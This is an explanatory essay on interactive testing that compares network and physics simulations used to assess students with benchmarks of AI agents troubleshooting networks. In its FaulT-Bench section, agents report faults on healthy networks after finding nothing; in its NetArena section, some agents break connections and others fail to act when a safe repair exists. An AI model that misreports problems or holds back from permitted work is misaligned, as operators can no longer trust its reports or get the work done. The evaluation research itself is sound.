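# Simulation-based and game-based tests of people as precedents for evaluating AI agents

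## What interactive tests record and how they support a claim

In an interactive test, what examinees face next depends on what they have already done. In an ordinary written exam, everyone gets the same question 12, whatever they wrote for question 11. In a flight simulator, a pilot who lets the speed drop too far on the approach faces a harder landing, and the examiner learns something from how the pilot copes.

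Since about 2000, test designers have built many interactive tests in which people repair simulated computer networks, run simulated cities or solve problems with scripted partners. One practical reason is that simulations let testers see how people act in situations that are expensive, slow or dangerous (Robert Mislevy, 2011, *Evidence-Centered Design for Simulation-Based Assessment*).

Evaluators of AI agents now have much the same job. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions in an environment. For example, it might open files, run commands and edit code until a program works. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines assessment broadly enough to allow the comparison, as a systematic way of getting information from which to draw inferences about "people, objects, or programs", although "programs" here presumably means courses of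 instruction, not software.

### Which tests count as interactive

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, call a setting interactive when an AI system works in a loop with something outside itself (tools, an environment, users or other agents), what it encounters next depends at least partly on its earlier behavior, and that dependence matters for the judgment being made. A twenty-turn dialogue with prompts written in advance is not interactive under this definition, because the system's answers cannot change later prompts. A short task with one tool call can be interactive if the result changes what the system sees next. The definition also excludes tool calls that serve only as hidden computation, such as using a calculator on the way to an answer, and written-out reasoning by itself, which changes nothing outside the model.

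They define an evaluation as a function E: X → Y, where X is everything the evaluator accepts as evidence and Y is the set of possible verdicts, such as a score, a ranking or a diagnostic report. X contains final answers when the test is a fixed question and trajectories when it is interactive. A trajectory is the full ordered record of what an agent saw and did in one attempt, including its tool calls, the resulting state changes, any replies from users or other agents, the costs and the final outcome. E also changes for an interactive test, because someone has to decide which properties of the trajectory count.

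The boundary is less sharp in practice. Xuan and colleagues exclude agent benchmarks that judge only the final output, yet their map of interactive evaluations includes many that come close to doing that. For tests of people, the most important part of the definition is that each situation depends on earlier actions, because this makes scoring hard.

### Starting from the claim

If every examinee takes a different route, the tester cannot write a simple answer key in advance. Evidence-centered design (ECD) is a test-building method that addresses this problem. Mislevy, Russell Almond and Linda Steinberg developed it in the late 1990s at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization. The designer first states the claim, then the behavior that would support it, then the tasks that bring out that behavior. Valerie Shute's *The Essence of ECD* describes three linked models for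 doing this, which the invented example below illustrates.

Suppose a training school wants to know whether its apprentices can find electrical faults methodically. It gives each apprentice a simulated circuit with a battery, a fuse, a switch and a lamp wired in a line. The lamp stays dark because one of the four parts has failed. The apprentice has a voltmeter and a box of spare parts.

The competency model represents what the tester wants to make claims about. Here it has one variable, skill at methodical fault-finding, which can be high or low. This skill is the construct, the testers' term for an ability or disposition that they want to measure but cannot observe directly.

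The evidence model contains rules that turn behavior into scored features, called observables, and a statistical model that links those observables to the construct. In the circuit, a good observable is whether the apprentice takes a reading that narrows down the possible faults before replacing anything. For example, if there is voltage at the midpoint, between the fuse and the switch, the battery and fuse work and the fault is in the switch or the lamp, and one more reading identifies which.

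The task model describes the situations that draw out the evidence, and these must allow for poor work as well as good. If the school supplied no spare parts, every apprentice would have to measure, so measuring would show little about skill, and if the screen marked the broken part in red, nobody would need to measure.

Design runs from claim to evidence to task, and interpreting a performance reverses that order, though Shute stresses that designers in practice work on all three models together. An argument connects the models, and Mislevy (2024) describes its parts in *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment*. The claim might be that an apprentice is skilled, and the data that she took her first reading at the midpoint. The warrant is the general belief that justifies the step from data to claim, in this case that people who find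 faults methodically tend to narrow down the possible causes first. Alternative explanations are ways the claim could be false for this apprentice even though the warrant holds in general. For example, she may have clicked there by accident. Conversely, a skilled apprentice who cannot work out how to drag the meter's probes will look unskilled. Testers use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

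Mislevy also counts what the tester already knows about the examinee as data. A teacher who knows what the class practiced last week can interpret the same performance differently than a stranger would. For an AI agent, the comparable fact would be whether its training data contained the task, which outside evaluators often cannot find out.

Researchers in educational data mining work from the other end, collecting logs first and looking for patterns afterwards. *Design and Discovery in Educational Assessment*, which takes its examples from a worldwide program of computer-networking courses, presents the two approaches as complementary and argues that moving back and forth between them improves practice. Mining alone would be a weak basis for testing agents, because an evaluator can easily collect thousands of trajectories before anyone has said what a given pattern in them would mean.

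### From clicks to scores

The lit lamp is product data, the final result that the examinee hands in. Process data are the record of the steps that led to it. One apprentice may light the lamp with two readings and one new part, while another swaps parts until something works. Only the process data distinguish them, because their product data are identical.

A simulator records process data such as mouse clicks, screen positions and times, and Mislevy notes that going straight from such low-level data to a construct usually works badly. Designers therefore interpret the data in stages. In the circuit example, a click at certain coordinates becomes "touched the probe to the terminal between fuse and switch". If the apprentice has not yet replaced anything, that action becomes "narrowed the suspects first". Counts of such patterns then go into the statistical model. The state of the circuit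 matters throughout, because the same reading narrows nothing once the apprentice has located the fault. Each stage is also an inference that can go wrong in its own way. For instance, a careless rule might count a probe that merely brushed a terminal as a reading.

The 2014 *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and NCME, defines two older terms for how good a score is. Reliability is the consistency of scores when the tester repeats the procedure. The chapter *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* counts random differences between samples of similar tasks as error, along with differences between qualified raters. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so strictly no test is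 valid in itself. A good result on the circuit may support the claim that an apprentice can trace a single fault in a simple circuit without supporting the claim that she can safely rewire a house. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because a simulator that mostly rewarded quick mouse work could rank the apprentices the same way every week.

### How evidence adds up

The statistical part of the evidence model is often a Bayesian network, a probability model that updates beliefs about hidden abilities as observables come in. The smallest version has one hidden variable with two states. Let skill be high or low, and suppose the tester thinks these equally likely before the test, so that P(high) = 0.5. Suppose also that a skilled apprentice narrows the suspects first with probability 0.8 and an unskilled one with probability 0.3. The apprentice does it. Bayes' theorem gives

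P(high | action) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

On a second circuit she does it again. The 0.73 is now the starting point, and the same calculation gives about 0.88.

Each such action multiplies the odds of high versus low skill by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and each failure to take it multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

| What the tester has seen | Odds, high to low | Belief that skill is high |
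|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.50 |
| Narrowed the suspects once | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| Narrowed them on both circuits | 7.11 | 0.88 |
| Narrowed them once, then failed to | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Failed to, on the only circuit so far | 0.29 | 0.22 |

How much an action changes the belief depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. An action that skilled and unskilled people take equally often has a ratio of one and should not change the belief, however impressive it looks in a log. The result also depends on how accurately those probabilities are estimated. If unskilled apprentices in fact narrowed the suspects 60% of the time, the first action would raise the belief only to 0.57.

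The second update also assumes that the two actions are independent once skill is taken into account. If the first action left only one possible next move, the second would add no evidence, and the belief should stay at 0.73, but the model would still raise it to 0.88. Testers call this remaining link between actions local dependence.

Real networks have more variables. In Shute's tennis illustration, overall skill depends on stroke, serve and footwork, and stroke depends on forehand and backhand. A player with a strong forehand and a weak backhand gets a medium estimate for stroke. Footwork carries the most weight, so a player with good strokes, a good serve and poor footwork gets an overall estimate between low and medium. A single observation, such as a medium forehand score (3 out of 6 on the rubric), changes the estimate for every other variable in the network.

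Mislevy warns against taking the hidden variables too literally. Two people can get the same estimate despite having quite different knowledge and habits. The tester reasons as if each person had some amount of the ability, and has to ask whether that approximation is good enough for the people being tested and the purpose of the test. With a language model, there is even less reason to assume that the same estimate reflects the same underlying abilities.

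### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation has five parts. The model is the language model. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it on a task. The environment is the simulated or real system the agent acts on and changes, such as a code repository. The trajectory is the record of one attempt at the task. The scorer, which may be a set of automatic checks, a person or another model, turns the trajectory or the environment's final state into a result. In ECD terms, the environment belongs to the task model and the scorer to the evidence model. No software corresponds to the competency model, so an evaluator can easily leave the claim unstated.

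Because the harness affects performance, Xuan and colleagues argue that naming the model is not enough to identify what was tested. They want reports to specify the tools, memory, permissions and software that coordinates the agent's steps, as well as the starting state, stopping rules and number of retries. Skeptics object that interactive evaluation therefore mixes the quality of a model with the quality of the engineering around it. Xuan and colleagues agree that it does, and recommend that evaluators comparing models hold the harness fixed and report it, while those comparing finished products treat it as part of what the test measures.

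They sorted a representative set of interactive benchmarks by the kind of interaction each one records and by what its scoring measures. Their main finding about current practice was that scoring concentrated on task success and gave little coverage to recovery from mistakes or robustness to disruption. Many benchmarks record whole trajectories but score only the final outcome. The set favored influential and widely used benchmarks, so it gives no reliable figure for how many do this.

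Pass/fail scoring can hide differences in the quality of agents' work. In coding, for example, two agents may both produce a patch that passes the hidden tests, even though one found the cause and made a small, local edit while the other made a brittle change fitted to the tests it could see. Both get the same score, although a maintainer would want to merge only the first patch.

One argument for scoring only the outcome is that it is easy to check whether the tests pass, whereas any process score depends on someone's opinion about how to work, and agents may learn to produce trajectories that merely look careful. Xuan and colleagues take both worries seriously, but reply that an outcome-only score also depends on an opinion, that all successful routes are equally good. They would base process scores on events in the environment, by causing a failure on purpose and checking whether the agent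 detects and repairs it, and would give an agent no credit for saying it is being careful. They would still report final success separately. This approach seems right when the claim is about how an agent works. When the claim is only that the job gets done, the outcome is enough, as they acknowledge.

Three questions apply to every case below, whether the examinee is a schoolchild or a language model: what the testers logged, how they turned actions into evidence, and how much the result depended on the particular task. A step missing from the log cannot become evidence later. To turn actions into evidence, somebody chose the observables and decided how much each should count, with or without a stated reason. Shute illustrates dependence on the task with Rafael Nadal, who did far better in major tournaments on clay than on grass or hard courts. A tester who watched him only on grass would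 have underrated him, and one who watched him only on clay might have overrated him. Different examinees find different tasks hard, which testers call person-by-task interaction, and a single task cannot show how large that effect is.

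## NetPASS and Packet Tracer, simulations of network troubleshooting

Computer networking suits interactive testing because software can check whether a network carries data between two machines. Switches link the machines at one site, and routers pass data between networks. Each machine has a numerical IP address, and one wrong digit can cut it off. Technicians configure switches and routers largely by typing commands, so a simulator can record much of their work as text. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has run a worldwide training program called the Networking Academy since 1997, and two generations of simulation-based tests came out of it.

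### The ability model behind NetPASS

The Academy, Educational Testing Service (ETS) and Mislevy built the earlier test, NetPASS, in the early 2000s. Students designed, implemented and troubleshot networks in it. *Specifying and Refining a Measurement Model for a Simulation-Based Assessment* (Levy and Mislevy, 2004) describes two difficulties in scoring such work. The work requires several kinds of knowledge and skill, in mixtures that vary with the situation, and the scores from one complex performance depend on one another.

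In *Psychometric Advances, Opportunities, and Challenges for Simulation-Based Assessment*, Levy (2012) calls the work of an evidence model's scoring rules "evidence identification" and the work of its statistical model "evidence accumulation". Levy and Mislevy's model does the accumulation for NetPASS. It resembles the circuit example above but is larger, with several hidden abilities and scores that can take more than two ordered values.

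To use such a model, someone has to supply the probability of each score at each level of ability. Suppose a score can be low, medium or high and depends on two abilities with five levels each. That makes 25 combinations of abilities and 50 separate probabilities to estimate for a single score. Levy and Mislevy replaced tables of this kind with an ordered item response model, a formula that produces the probabilities from a few parameters. A simple member of that family is

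P(X ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(b_k − θ)),

where X is the score, θ is the ability and b_k is a threshold for reaching category k. If the threshold is −1 for a medium score and 1 for a high one, the formula gives these values:

| Ability | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student (θ = 1) | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Weaker student (θ = −1) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

A high score here makes the odds that the student is the stronger of the two about 4.2 times as high, while a medium score does not change the odds.

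Levy and Mislevy took their first estimates of the probabilities from experts, then refined them with students' data using Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method draws thousands of plausible sets of values for all the unknowns, and it draws a set more often the better the set agrees with both the experts' estimates and the observed scores. The average of the draws becomes the new estimate. The more data there are, the less the new estimate depends on the experts' estimates.

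### Scoring the finished network

Packet Tracer, which followed NetPASS, is a simulator in which learners connect on-screen devices, type commands into them and watch data travel between them. By 2012 the Academy was teaching about a million students a year in more than 165 countries. *Putting ECD into Practice* (Rupp, Levy and colleagues, 2012) analyzed one Packet Tracer exam from the Academy's first networking course, using data from 2,269 learners.

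The exam network has two PCs, a router and a switch. Learners connect the devices with cables, assign addresses to ports on the router and the switch, correct a PC's address, and set names, passwords and login banners. Most instructors used the exam as practice for a later test on real equipment, but about 11% of classes used it for grades. The 280 learners in those classes did better than the other 1,989, as one would expect if grades motivated them.

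The exam's own scoring starts with 36 yes-or-no checks on the network the learner hands in. For example, a check might accept an address only if it falls within a given range. The software groups the checks into 20 items, and a learner gets credit for an item only if every check in it passes. Experts weighted the items to total 100 points and assigned them to four skills: connecting devices, basic configuration, IP addressing, and verification and troubleshooting.

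The checks agreed closely with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But all 36 came from a single small network, so we can't infer from the coefficient whether the same learner would do well on a different one. Some pairs of checks, such as setting a password on the router and on the switch, also agreed more closely than the abilities in the model could explain.

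The team then tested whether the four skills fit the data. A learner can either have or lack each skill, which gives 16 possible patterns. A statistical model that allowed all 16 fitted poorly on more than a quarter of the checks. The statisticians identified patterns that few or no learners showed, asked the subject experts whether the remaining ones made sense, and kept five. These start with no skills and add one at a time: connecting devices, basic configuration, addressing and troubleshooting. The reduced model fitted better and put 54% of the practice group in the pattern with all four skills. A separately built Bayesian network gave 86% of learners the same pattern as the first model. The experts found the order reasonable, but the Academy teaches the skills in the same order, so it may partly reflect the curriculum.

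### From raw commands to two components

Packet Tracer also recorded each command and when the learner typed it, but not clicks elsewhere in the interface. When the project began, nobody had agreed on rules for scoring these logs, and writing those rules took far longer than writing rules for scoring the finished network.

The first step was stemming, which replaces every form of a command with its full name, since Cisco equipment accepts abbreviations such as "conf t" for "configure terminal". The next step was tagging, which labels each command with its purpose. The team first tried to link every command directly to one of the 36 checks. This failed because some learners worked so inefficiently that it was unclear which check a command was for, and because the log missed part of some scored work, such as calculating the right address. The team then tried tagging commands by the learner's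 level of access to a device, but this proved too technical for learners and instructors.

The team settled on two sets of tags. The coarse set has four: management, configuration, verification and "fail", which marks commands with faulty syntax. The fine set has 23 tags for more specific actions. The team considered a set good if an expert could read a tagged log and follow what the learner was doing.

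The team then computed summary statistics for each learner, such as total time, number of commands, number of switches between devices and share of commands with each tag. They put eight measures, including the total exam score, into a principal component analysis, a method for finding a few weighted combinations of measures that capture most of the variation among learners. Two components accounted for about 60% of that variation. The table gives each measure's correlation with the two components in the practice and graded groups.

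| Measure | Inefficiency, practice | Inefficiency, graded | Effectiveness, practice | Effectiveness, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | .30 | −.18 | .76 | .85 |
| Number of commands | .86 | .83 | −.10 | .26 |
| Total time | .61 | .68 | −.38 | −.17 |
| Switches between devices | .84 | .76 | .10 | .38 |
| Share of management commands | .40 | .27 | .17 | .53 |
| Share of configuration commands | −.34 | −.78 | .78 | .18 |
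| Share of verification commands | .43 | .21 | .31 | .39 |
| Share of fail commands | −.14 | .41 | −.93 | −.84 |

The researchers chose the names "inefficiency" and "effectiveness" after seeing these correlations. Because the total score was one of the inputs, effectiveness partly duplicates the exam result, and inefficiency provides most of the new information. Some measures also correlate differently in the two groups. A high share of configuration commands is associated with effectiveness among learners who were practicing and with efficiency among those working for a grade, so a scoring rule tuned on one group could give misleading results for the other.

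The experts judged that the exam needed at least 36 commands. Learners used up to 336, but one log in the practice group contained only two. A learner who gives up that early looks efficient, and the team found that efficiency scores in the practice group tended to be slightly lower among learners who had mastered more skills. They concluded that for weak learners the measure reflects how short the log is. On average, the graded group scored higher than the practice group (81 points against 65) and also typed more commands (90 against 81). Efficiency and effectiveness rose together only among learners who had mastered at least the first two skills, and even among them one explained just 15% to 23% of the variation in the other.

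### Two learners with the same score

Rupp and colleagues compare two learners from the graded group who both scored 94.

| | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 49 | 104 |
| Total time | 2,357 seconds | 1,964 seconds |
| Switches between devices | 2 | 10 |
| Configuration commands | 30 | 35 |
| Management commands | 8 | 44 |
| Verification commands | 8 | 18 |
| Fail commands | 3 | 7 |
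| Efficiency score | 0.75 | −0.99 |

Learner 2 typed 55 more commands, 36 of them for management and 5 for configuration. The ten moves between devices may explain much of this, because a technician who returns to a Cisco device usually has to enter the right command mode again. Learner 1 seems to have finished most of the work on one device before moving to the next, which suggests working from a plan.

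But Learner 2 finished more than six minutes sooner. Learner 1 took about 48 seconds per command and Learner 2 about 19, so Learner 1 may have thought before typing while Learner 2 worked by trial and error. Learner 1 still gets a much better efficiency score, because the score gives more weight to commands and device switches than to time. Rupp and colleagues ask whether efficiency should mean speed, a more direct route, or a route closer to what the course teaches.

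Whether Learner 2's route is worse depends on what the tester wants to claim about the learner. If the claim is only that the learner can produce a working network, Rupp and colleagues say the tester doesn't need process data. If it concerns planning, the many device switches count against Learner 2. If it concerns care, the ten extra verification commands could count in Learner 2's favor, although the log cannot show whether they were deliberate checks or signs of confusion. On a live network, the order of the commands would matter too, since a route that cuts off other users for a minute is worse than a longer one that never does. The summary statistics cannot show this because they include counts and times but not the network's condition after each command.

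### AI agents on faulty networks

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, December 2025) presents NIKA, the AI agent benchmark closest to Packet Tracer's troubleshooting work. NIKA runs real networking software on virtual devices and introduces a fault, defined by a device, a component and a root cause, such as a switch, one of its ports and a link that is down. It has 640 incidents built from 54 kinds of fault. The agent has more than 30 tools for testing connections, reading routing tables and retrieving logs. It must decide whether anything is wrong (detection), which component is responsible (localization) and why (root cause), and the scorer compares its answers with the fault that NIKA introduced.

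Wang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 150 incidents, running each model twice.

| Model | Detection | Localization | Root cause | Tool calls per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 28.4 |

GPT-5 detected 89% of the faults but found the cause of only 55%. Wang and colleagues read the logs and saw that when symptoms were indirect, the agent tended to stop at a vague explanation such as "link unstable", even though the network's counters showed corrupted or dropped data that pointed to a more specific cause. As the average network size increased from 11 to 27 to 101 nodes, detection stayed fairly stable, but accuracy in locating faults and identifying their causes fell.

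As in Packet Tracer, the stronger examinee did more: GPT-5 made almost twice as many tool calls as GPT-5-mini and took about 50% longer. Successful GPT-5 runs used a wider range of application-level tests, such as fetching a web page from a server, which can reveal faults that occur even when basic connections work. Scoring agents by how few calls they made would have ranked these three models in the reverse order of their accuracy.

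All 150 incidents in NIKA contained a fault, so an agent that always answered "something is wrong" would score 100% on detection. To judge how far to trust an agent's reports, one also needs to know how often it reports a fault in a healthy network.

### Healthy networks and mistaken reports

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) measured that second rate in August 2026. It has 200 scenarios on eight networks, at least two of which started as Packet Tracer exercises published by practitioners. Each scenario comes with a ticket, a short message from someone reporting a problem. In 80 scenarios the ticket describes a real fault correctly. In 24 it blames the wrong device, in another 24 it gives the wrong cause, and in the other 72 it reports a fault on a healthy network.

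Tseng and colleagues ran three agents three times on every scenario, with 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the other was SADE, which adds written troubleshooting procedures. The third agent used GPT-5 in ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls. GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The main score ranges from 0 to 1, with 70% of the weight on a correct diagnosis and 30% on the explanation.

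| Scenario | Average outcome score |
|---|---|
| Real fault, accurate ticket | 0.932 |
| Real fault, wrong device blamed | 0.957 |
| Real fault, wrong cause given | 0.911 |
| Healthy network, false report | 0.820 |

The agents handled misleading tickets well when there was a fault to find, because they could observe its symptoms directly. On healthy networks, they still reported a fault in 17% of the runs that produced an answer. The logs show that in those runs the agents usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept probing until they found a harmless condition to name as the cause.

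The wording of the ticket also affected scores. Tseng and colleagues rewrote each false report in several styles without changing the network. When a confident, non-technical reporter named a definite cause, the average score was 0.820, the same as for the original technical ticket. It fell to 0.638 when the same reporter sounded unsure, and to 0.497 when the ticket also left out details such as device names and addresses. False alarms rose from 16% to 35% and then 47%. Their explanation is that an agent can test and refute a definite claim, whereas a vague complaint contains nothing specific to rule out.

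An operator's trust in an agent's fault reports should depend on its false-alarm rate. In the best case, the ReAct agent would report a fault in every broken network. Each report would then multiply the odds that the network is broken by about 6 on the original tickets, where the false-alarm rate was 16%, and by about 2 on the tickets stripped of detail, where it was 45%.

In FaulT-Bench, the judge also scores an agent's reasoning on how well the agent's observations support it, how logical it is and how complete it is. On the healthy networks, SADE had the highest reasoning score of the three agents (0.933) but also the most false alarms (24%). Tseng and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that SADE's procedures gave it more things to find. A high reasoning score did not guarantee a correct conclusion, so it can't replace a measure of whether the agent was right.

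The averages above leave out runs that ended without an answer. This makes little difference on the original tickets, where 5% of runs gave no answer, but a large difference elsewhere. On the tickets without detail, Claude Code gave no answer in 49% of its runs and averaged 0.283 in the rest. Counting the unanswered runs as zero would lower its average to about 0.14.

GPT-5 in a ReAct loop scored 0.941 on the accurately reported faults in FaulT-Bench, but with the same type of agent it found the cause of only 55.3% of the faults in NIKA. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks use different faults and FaulT-Bench gives partial credit. FaulT-Bench's tickets also include the location of the symptoms, while NIKA's agents start without a user's report.

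### What happens along the way

NIKA tests only diagnosis, and FaulT-Bench grades the agent's written proposal for a repair, so neither tests whether an agent can carry out a repair. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores the agent's actions. Its tasks are planning the capacity of a data center, repairing routing faults and fixing the rules that control traffic between small software services. An attempt is correct if the network's final state matches the target, and safe if every state along the way satisfies the task's constraints. NetArena also measures latency, meaning the time or number of steps the agent takes.

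This partly answers the question about Learner 2, because it can distinguish a longer but harmless route from one that breaks something on the way. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that assigned wrong addresses while repairing a fault and cut working connections. They also found overly cautious agents that often failed to act when a safe repair existed. Such an agent can score well on safety, much as a learner who gives up after two commands scores well on efficiency, so these measures are informative only alongside correctness.

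NetArena generates its tasks automatically. For planning tasks, it applies a random series of actions to a starting network and uses the result as the target. For repair tasks, it introduces hidden errors, and the agent must restore the healthy state by any route. An evaluator can therefore generate as many tasks as the budget allows, which reduces the statistical error. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 1.4 points with 5,000. Zhou and colleagues compared five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. On 100 planning tasks, the best agent's interval overlapped heavily with those of two others, and on 5,000 the overlap disappeared. Average correctness was 24% across the large sets. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current agents,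 but adding tasks narrows the interval whatever the model.

More tasks from one generator do not make the test broader, however. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on the planning tasks that NetArena generates. A model trained only on tasks of middle difficulty scored perfectly on those tasks but failed at the hardest level, while a model trained on a mixture of levels scored above 0.96 at every level. New tasks stop an agent from memorizing answers, but a high score may still mean only that the agent has practiced on this generator.

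### Which design steps the agent benchmarks take

The table sets the three benchmarks beside the Packet Tracer exam, following the order of ECD.

| | Packet Tracer exam | NIKA | FaulT-Bench | NetArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities in the model | Four networking skills | None | None | None |
| Record of the process | Commands and times | Tool calls, replies and network state | Tool calls, outputs and notes | Actions and resulting states |
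| Process measures | Two components from tagged commands | Time, tokens and tool calls | A judge's rating of reasoning | Safety at each step, latency |
| Combining results | Weighted total and skill patterns | Average for each question | Average for each type of ticket | Average with confidence interval |

All three specify their tasks carefully, and they can describe the state of the network as well as the commands. NIKA stores a snapshot of the true state at every tool call, so a reader can compare the agent's conclusions with what was happening in the network. All three also have explicit rules for identifying evidence. Tseng and colleagues come closest to working from a claim. They ask whether agents verify a report before acting on it, and test this by varying the report one feature at a time. They acknowledge that their judge is a language model, whereas the Packet Tracer team had experts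 read the tagged logs.

The benchmark has no model of an agent's abilities and does not accumulate evidence about them. Wang and colleagues report separate averages for detection, localization and root cause, but these are kinds of question, not the abilities an agent needs to answer them. An agent could miss a root cause because it lacks knowledge of a protocol, chooses the wrong tool or stops too early, and the average would be the same in each case. Levy warned in 2012 that people had sometimes rushed to adopt simulation technology before they had the assessment methods needed to use it sensibly.

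The simpler approach is defensible. Someone choosing between two agents for a known kind of work mostly needs the success rate and the cost, and an ability model adds assumptions that may be wrong. Such a model is also hard to estimate from so few examinees. Rupp and colleagues had 2,269 learners, while the main FaulT-Bench results come from 1,800 runs by only three agents. Repeated runs show precisely how one agent does on each task, but they show little about which abilities are correlated across agents.

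The method Levy and Mislevy used for NetPASS may be one way around this, because it starts from experts' estimates and corrects them with data. Network engineers could estimate, for example, how likely an agent is to find a routing fault if it knows the protocol but tends to stop early. Their estimates would come mostly from experience with human technicians, so evaluators would still need enough varied agents and tasks to find out where the estimates are wrong.

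## Physics Playground and commercial games used as hidden tests

The learners who took the Packet Tracer exam knew it was an exam. Valerie Shute of Florida State University wanted to measure people without interrupting what they were doing, and her approach was named stealth assessment around 2005. The assessment runs inside a game, where software logs what players do, picks out the actions that count as evidence, and updates its estimates of the players' abilities. It may then use those estimates to choose the next task or offer help. Shute intended it mainly for teaching, but testers can also use the final estimates as scores.

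Stealth assessment depends on evidence-centered design (ECD). Shute and Rahimi argue in *Evidence-Centered Foundations of Stealth Assessment* that without ECD it would be "opportunistic data mining", because a game produces a lot of data and very little of it is evidence for anything in particular.

### From a drawing to an estimate

Physics Playground is a two-dimensional puzzle game for middle-school and high-school students. The player has to get a green ball to a red balloon by drawing objects, which then fall, swing and collide according to the laws of mechanics. Shute and Moore (2017), in *Consistency and Validity in Game-Based Stealth Assessment*, describe an early version with 74 levels, in which players could draw four kinds of simple machine: ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards. In one level, the ball sits in a hanging cradle in the middle of the screen and the balloon is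 at the top left. A player can draw a pendulum on the right that swings into the cradle and sends the ball toward the balloon, but a ramp would probably not help.

Any solution earns a silver trophy, and a solution that uses few objects, usually three or fewer, earns gold. The log also records the time spent, the number of restarts and the ball's path.

The ability model has three layers: overall understanding of physics at the top, then two broad topics, energy and angular momentum, and then knowledge of each of the four machines. The evidence has to enter at the bottom, so the software must first identify which machine a player has drawn, even though everyone draws differently. Rahimi, Almond and colleagues give the rule for a pendulum in *Getting the First and Second Decimals Right*. The object must have touched the ball, be pinned to something, have rotated more than 20 degrees, and have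 some rotational speed. The software's machine labels agreed with human raters more than 95% of the time. Taken literally, though, the rule would miss the pendulum in the level described above, which moves the ball by hitting the cradle.

Once the software has identified the machine a player used, it treats the trophy she earned as the observable. In Shute and Moore's example, a player solves the same level twice, earning silver with a lever and gold with a pendulum. The silver trophy updates the estimate of her lever knowledge, and the gold trophy updates the estimate of her pendulum knowledge. These updates change the estimates for energy and angular momentum, which in turn change the estimates for ramps and springboards, which she has not used.

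After the two solutions, the network gives her a probability of 0.51 of being high on angular momentum, 0.46 of being medium and 0.03 of being low. Shute and Moore subtract the probability of low from the probability of high, which gives 0.48, and report a student as having mastered a topic if the difference is at least 0.34. By that rule she has mastered angular momentum, although the network's probability that she is only medium is almost as high. The two solutions are also not independent evidence, because she already knew the level by the second attempt.

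Rahimi and colleagues published one of the probability tables that connect the variables in a later version of the game. The table gives the chance that a student's understanding of force and motion is high, medium or low for each level of overall physics understanding.

| Force and motion | If high on physics overall | If medium overall | If low overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
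| Medium | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Low | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Suppose a student is equally likely to be high, medium or low on physics overall, and her play then shows that she is high on force and motion. By Bayes' theorem, we divide each entry in the top row by the row's total of 1.58, and the probability that she is high on physics overall rises from 0.33 to 0.62. If her play shows instead that she is low on force and motion, the probability that she is low overall rises to 0.96. A low result is much more informative than a high one because force and motion is an easy topic in this table, so many students of medium ability are also high on it. The project's subject experts were physicists. Rahimi and colleagues advise explaining such tables to experts in plain language and asking whether the values make sense.

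### Building levels to fill gaps in the evidence

Because the team owned the game, it could change the game when there was too little evidence about a concept. The later version covers nine physics concepts, and the designers made a table, called a Q-matrix, listing which concepts each level gives evidence about. The table showed too few levels for Newton's second and third laws. The second law relates force, mass and acceleration, so to give evidence about it, players must be able to change an object's mass, which drawing did not allow. The team therefore built a new type of level in which players cannot draw and instead move sliders for mass, gravity and air resistance.

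After pilot testing, the designers also dropped some of the evidence they had expected to use. Time spent on a level, for example, was a poor indicator of physics understanding.

A Physics Playground level can be hard because the physics is hard, or because the balloon sits behind obstacles and the player has to draw precisely. Test designers usually try to remove the second kind of difficulty, since it is construct-irrelevant variance. Rahimi and colleagues keep some of it because players lose interest in a game that is too easy. They rate each level separately for both kinds, which helps them order the levels, but failing a level rated high on both is still ambiguous evidence.

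### Checking the physics estimates

Shute and Moore first checked whether the scores were consistent. Because players chose their own levels and had not all attempted the same ones, the researchers picked 29 levels that more than 100 students had solved and calculated the reliability of gold trophies among 110 of the 168 students. The reliability was high, at 0.87, but it describes the students who got through the most popular levels, most of which were easy or medium. Gold trophies on easy levels correlated 0.77 with those on medium levels and only 0.53 with those on hard ones.

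The game's estimate of physics understanding correlated 0.41 with a written physics test that students had taken before playing. For comparison, the written test correlated 0.60 with a second version of itself, which the students took after about four hours of play.

The main validity study, *Maximizing learning without sacrificing the fun* (Shute, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 263 students in grades 9 to 11 at one school in the southeastern United States. A control group of 64 never played, so the correlations can rest on at most 199 students. The players spent about four hours on the game over six class days and took an 18-question test before and after. The game's overall estimate correlated 0.36 with the first test and 0.40 with the second. Correlations for single topics were lower, from 0.14 for torque on the first test to 0.35 for energy on the second, though the test had too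 few questions per topic to measure each one very precisely.

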